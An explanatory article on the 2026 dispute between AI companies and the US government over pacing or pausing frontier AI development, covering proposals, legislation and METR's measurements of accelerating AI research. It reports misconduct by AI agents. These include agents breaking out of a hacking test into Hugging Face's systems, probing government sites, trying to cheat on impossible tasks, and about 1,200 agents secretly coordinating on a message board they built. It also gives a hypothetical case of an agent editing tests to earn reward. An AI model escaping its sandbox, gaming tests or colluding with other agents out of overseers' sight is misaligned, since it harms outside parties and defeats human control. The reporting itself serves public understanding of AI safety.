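# Disagreement between AI developers and governments over slowing AI development to keep it under control

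## The companies, the officials and the events before September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of four companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems called for slower progress, so that work on keeping those systems under control could catch up. President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is, whether China would overtake the United States during a slowdown, and why a company would ask for government regulation. Industry and government are also each divided. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia did not join the call, and some members of Congress want stricter limits than the four leaders asked for.

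### Basic terms

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. First, in pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers and correct the numbers until the network predicts the material well. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks and reward successful attempts. A large training run can occupy data centers for weeks or months, so a company can announce that it has halted one.

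A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that builds such models. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that in 2023 prompted the first prominent call for a pause, was a frontier model at the time but is now far less capable than the leading models.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent told to fix a program may open files, run tests, search the web and start over several times before a person checks its work. Developers also run agents in large groups, or swarms.

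*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without having anything like malice. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests can learn to edit the tests, which earns the reward without producing the working program the developer wanted. *Capability* is how much a system can do, whatever goal it pursues. Much of the dispute is about whether capability is growing faster than alignment.

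*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Ruwitch described it as the ultimate fear behind the September appeals. If an agent exceeds its instructions for an afternoon and its operators then switch it off, they have kept control. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Either could cause a catastrophe. *Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or human extinction.

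*Recursive self-improvement* occurs when AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Models already write code and run experiments for the companies that make them. If each generation shortens the time needed to build the next, capabilities could grow faster and faster while the people who test the models work at the same speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the process has started. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026.

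Researchers usually use *superintelligence* to mean a system that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government documents. In official American usage, the term therefore covers ordinary customer-service chatbots as well as the hypothetical systems that worry researchers.

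### The companies and their leaders

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. A group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has since presented itself as the more cautious of the two companies. They are close commercial rivals, and by the summer of 2026 both had begun preparing to sell shares to the public.

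Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024. On August 5, 2026, he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations, including the development of Gemini, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Press reports in September often still described Hassabis as the head of Google's AI work, but when he backed a slower pace five weeks after the change, he no longer ran the teams that would have to slow down. Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google.

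Elon Musk is the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and also leads xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX has renamed xAI as SpaceXAI. Musk also co-founded OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and is another large developer of AI models. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most of the other companies use for training. Nvidia mainly sells equipment to frontier developers, so a slowdown would affect Huang as a supplier.

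### The officials

Trump is in his second term as president, and JD Vance is vice president. Michael Kratsios is assistant to the president for science and technology and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Scott Bessent is Treasury secretary.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a post that reporters called "AI czar". He and Kratsios signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed for "global AI dominance". By September 2026 he had left that post and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory body with no regulatory power. When he attacked the companies' proposal that month, he was an influential ally of the president but had no authority over the companies.

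Mike Johnson, a Republican from Louisiana, is Speaker of the House of Representatives. He is part of Congress, not the administration, and largely decides which bills reach a vote in the House.

### From the 2023 letter to the Paris speech

People were calling for AI development to slow down before the companies supported the idea. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. No leading laboratory stopped, and in July 2023 Musk announced a competing AI company, xAI.

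Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the letter, but all three signed this statement. It proposed no particular remedy, so an executive who signed it could believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a six-month pause would not help. Amodei has since said that he rejected a pause at the time because the models of 2023 were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and he thought researchers could have learned little from them in the extra months.

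In 2023 the executives asked for regulation. In May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, and he proposed safety standards and independent audits. Amodei testified in July and recommended a testing and auditing regime for new models, along with tighter security around the chips and software needed to build them. Neither man asked the senators to slow the technology down. Also in July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. In October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.

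Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, but he did not issue a fuller order until June 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026).

Vance told foreign governments about the new attitude at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He repeated that suspicion in September 2026, when he said that companies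 "begging the government to regulate them" reminded him of a Trojan horse.

The companies moved unevenly toward restraint. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, but in May 2025, only 16 months before the requests of September 2026, he told Senator Ted Cruz that a European-style system of prior government approval would be disastrous. The four leaders who made those requests had declined to pause in 2023, although Musk alone had signed that year's letter. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Given his signature, that can be true only of more recent calls.

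### The summer of 2026

Anthropic called for a way to slow or suspend development in early June, about three months before Amodei published his essay in September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic reported intrusions by its own models soon afterwards. In late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to give society time to adjust. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers petitioned the US government to help pace the automation of AI research, and Amodei also signed.

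Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body in a July essay to test frontier models before release. Musk suggested in an interview the same month that competitors should review one another's models.

In August the US government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, though NDTV found its terms still unclear a month later. Also in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company said publicly that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI had therefore slowed part of its own work before any of the leaders publicly agreed that the industry should slow down.

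### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The subject reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

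*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon found the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He wanted the laboratories to coordinate, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him as willing to consider "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". These proposals went further than anything the four leaders would endorse later that week.

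Employees had resigned over safety before at both companies, and another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left about two weeks earlier, complaining of underinvestment in safety. More unusually, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. The figure is his own judgement, and there is no agreed method for checking it. His statement about the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because he was describing work he directs. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, sided with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

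### Timeline, September 8 to 29, 2026

- September 8: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- September 12, 10 a.m. Eastern time: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asks for slower growth in capabilities.
- September 12, 11 a.m. to 7 p.m.: Musk, Altman and Hassabis back him, in that order, on X.
- September 13: Trump, on a visit to Ireland, rejects a slowdown, and the next day he calls the campaign against AI a conspiracy.
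- Week of September 21: Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agree to share information on AI dangers.
- September 25: OpenAI halts training of its latest models, its second such stop in three months, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).
- September 29: Trump and the leaders of six companies (Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg) sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

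## Pause, slowdown and pacing as company leaders use the words

News reports in 2026 used "pause", "slowdown" and "pacing" almost interchangeably, although company leaders and lawmakers attach different rules to each word. For example, Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signers of a July 2026 employee petition had urged the US government to slow AI development. In the petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers asked only that the US government back international work on technical means and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask anyone to change speed now.

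An employee could therefore sign without believing that a slowdown was already due, which probably helps explain why the list became so long and varied. The letter's page lists 1,171 signers, while Mowshowitz put the number at 1,224. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's Superintelligence Lab, also signed. The signers turned to the government because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of research. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government joined in. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter,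 while Meta declined to comment.

### Five restrictions

Five kinds of restriction appear in the debate. They differ in what they forbid, who can impose them and how they end.

| Restriction | What developers may not do | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full moratorium | Train or develop any model above a set level | Governments, or all the leading developers by agreement | A date, or evidence that a safety condition holds |
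| Pause on one kind of work | Build models that improve themselves | Congress and a new federal agency, in Khanna's bill | Federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the work |
| Pacing | Advance to more capable models before safety work has caught up | Companies at first, with outside evaluators checking; later, governments | No single end: each advance waits for its own safeguards |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Use a new frontier model straight away to build its successors | Anthropic for its own models; Congress, if it adopts Amodei's proposal | A set number of days |
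| Holding back a release | Offer a finished model to the public | Usually the developer | The developer's judgement that the safeguards suffice |

None of the four leaders who backed slower progress in September asked for a moratorium. In his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

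His company had sounded more open to the idea in June, when it said the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work, as quoted by Metz and Ghaffary. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic was asking for that option in June and Amodei was refusing to use it in November, but an option that nobody can feasibly use is of little value. Either Amodei has grown more doubtful since June, or he means something larger by "pausing AI development" than his company did.

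Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, wants to ban self-improving AI. He called for the ban in a video released the same day as Amodei's first essay, saying that the plan "doesn't go nearly far enough", as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported. By the end of September he had a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, so companies could still build other frontier models with its permission.

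How much such a ban would stop depends on how it defines self-improving AI. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna told NBC he meant AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings", and that nobody can build it yet. Under that definition, the ban would not halt any current project. If a model counts as improving itself whenever it writes code for its successor, the ban would affect much of the work at the leading companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems.

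Amodei prefers the word *pacing*, which he wrote in September "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a simpler explanation from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off. Others, including Noahpinion in *should we pace ai self improvement*, use the word for any deliberate slowing of capabilities, which would include a six-month moratorium. An executive who endorses "pacing" has therefore promised very little until he says how much slower he would go and by what rule.

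A company can hold back a release, fully or partly, without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI limited access to its GPT-6 Astra model in September because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Later that month, it cancelled the release of Astra's successor after that model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

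### Amodei's three steps

The September essay proposes three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order. The first is *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) says they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Although evaluators do not slow development by themselves, Amodei regards them as the key to verification, since without them rivals and governments would have to take a company's word that it had slowed.

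Limits on speed begin with *democratic coordination*, in which frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of these agreements would need government support, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. Under *global coordination*, democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. In November Amodei described this step more specifically, as the United States cooperating with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

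Amodei hoped that all this might buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Parekh (2026) recalls in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei suggested two ways to set the limit. Governments or companies could cap the computing power used for capabilities research, or block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. In November, Amodei chose the second.

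### The five principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements. Parekh describes them roughly as follows:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
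3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside assessors would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* Developers would have to wait before using a new model to build better ones.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* A qualified agency would block models that reached set capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap slows careful and careless developers alike. He also wants any federal law to set mainly minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. He adds that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that passage and agrees with it.

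Parekh observes that combining capability thresholds with testing that can block a training run comes close to requiring a license to train. Amodei is therefore closer to Khanna, whose agency would also license training, than their September exchange suggested. His proposal is also hard to square with the word "undesirable". An agency that stops a company from training a model above some level until its safeguards improve has imposed a pause, in the ordinary sense of a stop that lasts until a condition is met. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted every laboratory to stop at the same level, whereas Amodei's agency would stop a developer whose safeguards fell short and let a better-prepared rival continue. If no developer could meet the standard, though, the effect would be a moratorium.

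### How the speed limit works

Amodei uses the term full recursive self-improvement for a model building its successor with no human involvement. He calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He thinks current models cannot do it, but that models may be able to in the near future. His speed limit would keep people involved by forcing a delay between model generations.

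When a company trains a model that advances the frontier, it may not use that model for research on more capable successors until a waiting period has passed. During the wait, the company may use the model for safety work, and its staff are supposed to study it. Amodei compares the mechanism to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei recommends that the law set a period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, stresses this difference and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time.

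The rule therefore sets a fixed wait, and a model's capability matters only for deciding whether the wait applies. Under a voluntary rule, the company judges whether a new model advances the frontier, so a developer that wanted to avoid the wait could make many small improvements and argue that none of them was an advance. The wait also ends after 14 days regardless of what the staff find. If they discovered something alarming on the thirteenth day, keeping the model out of research any longer would take a separate decision. An agency with the power to extend the wait would partly solve this problem.

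If only the newest model could build the next one, and AI had cut the building time to zero, a 14-day wait would still limit a company to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. If a generation still takes months to build, two weeks make little difference. For the short version, Amodei claims only that a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from starting on its successor immediately. His rule guards against a sudden acceleration more than it slows present work, which fits Eth's picture of the rocket engine. It also has a loophole, since the company's older models can continue the research while the newest one waits.

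Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this delay. The company pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

### OpenAI's leaders and the idea of a ceiling

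Pachocki called for restraint six days before Amodei did. In his September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*, he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that "broader interventions are required", according to The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*.

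Altman endorsed pacing on September 12, saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Two days later he explained in a longer post, which The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* summarises, that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. OpenAI had begun to write *safety cases* before large reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. Writing one before the run means the company has to justify making a model more capable, whereas older policies mostly concerned the decision to release it.

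Altman also said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which compares it with a speed that nobody will observe. If AI is making AI research faster, a company could improve its models more quickly in 2027 than in 2026 and still truthfully say it had paced itself. Amodei's wording in September was firmer: he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But he too expected that progress would "still seem fast".

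In November OpenAI's leaders shifted their focus from the speed of AI development to limits on the level it reaches. In an essay on November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone". Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he wants an industry standard to specify a first limit and the milestones for passing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say what that limit should be or when it should start. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

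Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. Researchers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the cross-entropy loss, and raising the base of the logarithm to it gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better. Exame reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, which are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5 if the logarithms are natural. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know which ones. That range is an extrapolation, and he does not propose it as the limit.

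Perplexity has the advantage that a company can calculate it during pretraining, long before a product exists. Exame points out that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, because each laboratory uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score. The second problem is serious because that later training includes reinforcement learning, which OpenAI itself paused in the summer and now writes safety cases for. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

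On November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits, which could rise over time, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far more intelligent than its overseers. They also argue that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with the first criteria centred on whether people can monitor the models.

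Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei in limiting capabilities, but less far in involving government. Amodei would let capabilities rise as long as safety kept up, while Altman and Brockman would limit how far machines may surpass people even if alignment had succeeded. They have yet to show how a score for predicting text could measure that distance. Amodei also wants Congress to act and an agency to enforce the result, whereas OpenAI's text, as Parekh notes, names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. That is consistent with Altman's statement to a senator in 2025 that prior government approval would be disastrous.

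### What Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Demis Hassabis said of Amodei's plan that "the details need working through" but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", which does not commit him to any particular restriction. The standards body he had proposed in July would concentrate on areas relevant to national security. Huamani reports that Hassabis would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and that the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford expert staff and enough computing power. It could delay the release of a model that failed its tests, but it would affect the speed of research only if testing began during training.

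Elon Musk said "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold newly developed capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. On this account, he supported only holding back releases. This fits with his summer proposal that competitors review each new model, which he thought would take "a week or two". He trusted competitors more than officials to do this because he thought officials would usually lack the technical understanding to decide whether a model should be released.

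The four leaders who, according to headlines, agreed to slow down held widely different positions. Amodei's plan extended to training, Altman supported it and preferred to begin without the government, Hassabis approved of its direction, and Musk expected research to continue as before.

### The executives who disagree

Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects both coordinated slowing and new laws. "The market forces are already there", he said, "we don't need any new laws". He thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident that it has something the market will appreciate, and that it can pursue innovation and safety at the same time. The argument is strongest where customers bear the harm and can see it, since a business that buys an unreliable agent will switch to another supplier. It is weaker where the harm falls on outsiders, as when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging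 Face, which was not the customer for those models.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta denies that laboratories need to slow down together, though he does not deny that an individual laboratory may need to slow down. In a post that Huamani quotes, he wrote that each laboratory has both the duty and the motive to train its models no faster than it safely can, and that legal liability gives it a further reason to prevent harm. His chief scientist Zhao had signed the July letter, which assumes that competition stops companies from slowing alone. Zuckerberg's position depends on that assumption being false, or at least on liability being strong enough to outweigh competitive pressure. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable, but he disagrees that liability can ensure safety without regulation.

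Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, takes a middle position. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but said a handful of companies must not control the process and that other countries and academic researchers should take part.

### A company that stops releasing models but keeps improving them

If a frontier developer announced that it would release no new models for a year but kept training better ones for its own engineers, newspapers would probably report a pause. The company would also have shown all the restraint that Musk thought likely. Yet competitors who review models before release would have nothing to review, and the market pressure Huang describes would not apply to models that nobody can buy.

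A full moratorium would forbid the arrangement once training passed the agreed level. Khanna's bill would allow it only with a license, and would ban it if the models had begun to improve themselves, as defined in the final law. Amodei's speed limit would also apply, because finishing a frontier model triggers the wait even if no one outside the company ever uses it. But the company could resume its research after the set number of days, so the speed limit alone would let the internal models keep improving all year. To prevent that, a regulator would need the thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle, and evaluators inside the company to report when it reached one.

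Models can do harm before they are released. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems were still in testing, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the intrusion. Altman acknowledged in September that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on the deployment of finished models, and wrote that attention now had to shift to their development.

In the autumn, Anthropic paused general releases while it still had newer models in-house. It also delayed its next training run, internal deployment and the use of new models in research. A company that paused only general releases might speed up development, because the chips that would have served customers of the new model would be free for research.

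## The developers' argument that control needs more time

Dario Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Neither fact settles the matter by itself, because a technology can improve quickly without becoming dangerous, and a company can often repair a faulty product while its research continues. The conclusion that developers should slow the growth of capabilities needs four premises:

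1. AI is speeding up AI research, so capabilities are growing faster than before.
2. Current models sometimes act against instructions in ways their developers fail to prevent.
3. A more capable system with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.
4. Developers can turn extra time into better control.

Measurements and detailed investigations now support the claims about speed and misbehaviour. The claim about catastrophe is still a forecast, and there is little direct evidence about what extra time would achieve.

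### AI is speeding up AI research

The most thorough measurement covers only one company, Anthropic. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, finishing in late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

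METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score so that researchers can compare models from different years. It found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. METR also judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

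The estimate depends on METR's method. Other methods gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

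Much of the evidence also comes from models the public has never used. METR included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's earlier figure, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. A well-informed outsider could therefore have doubted the acceleration in good faith.

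A faster pace does not prove that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would have added about 0.8, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate. In informal polls, employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

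Amodei described the change as the start of recursive self-improvement. METR's findings support a weaker claim, since Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The process would run away only if each gain in speed produced further gains, and one doubling cannot show that. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

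Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would also show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's reading of evidence that METR itself thought open to several interpretations.

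Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring, putting the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the company had plausibly passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

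The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further a few days earlier, saying that on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. The distinction matters for this premise because a company's expectation about its next models is weaker evidence than a measurement of its current ones.

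### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident is the best-documented case of frontier models acting against their instructions. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

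OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents built on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The internal model was the main one involved. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the weakness they specified.

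Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat. While doing so, they noticed traces of one another in a software store they all used, and on the evening of July 8 one of them set up a message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

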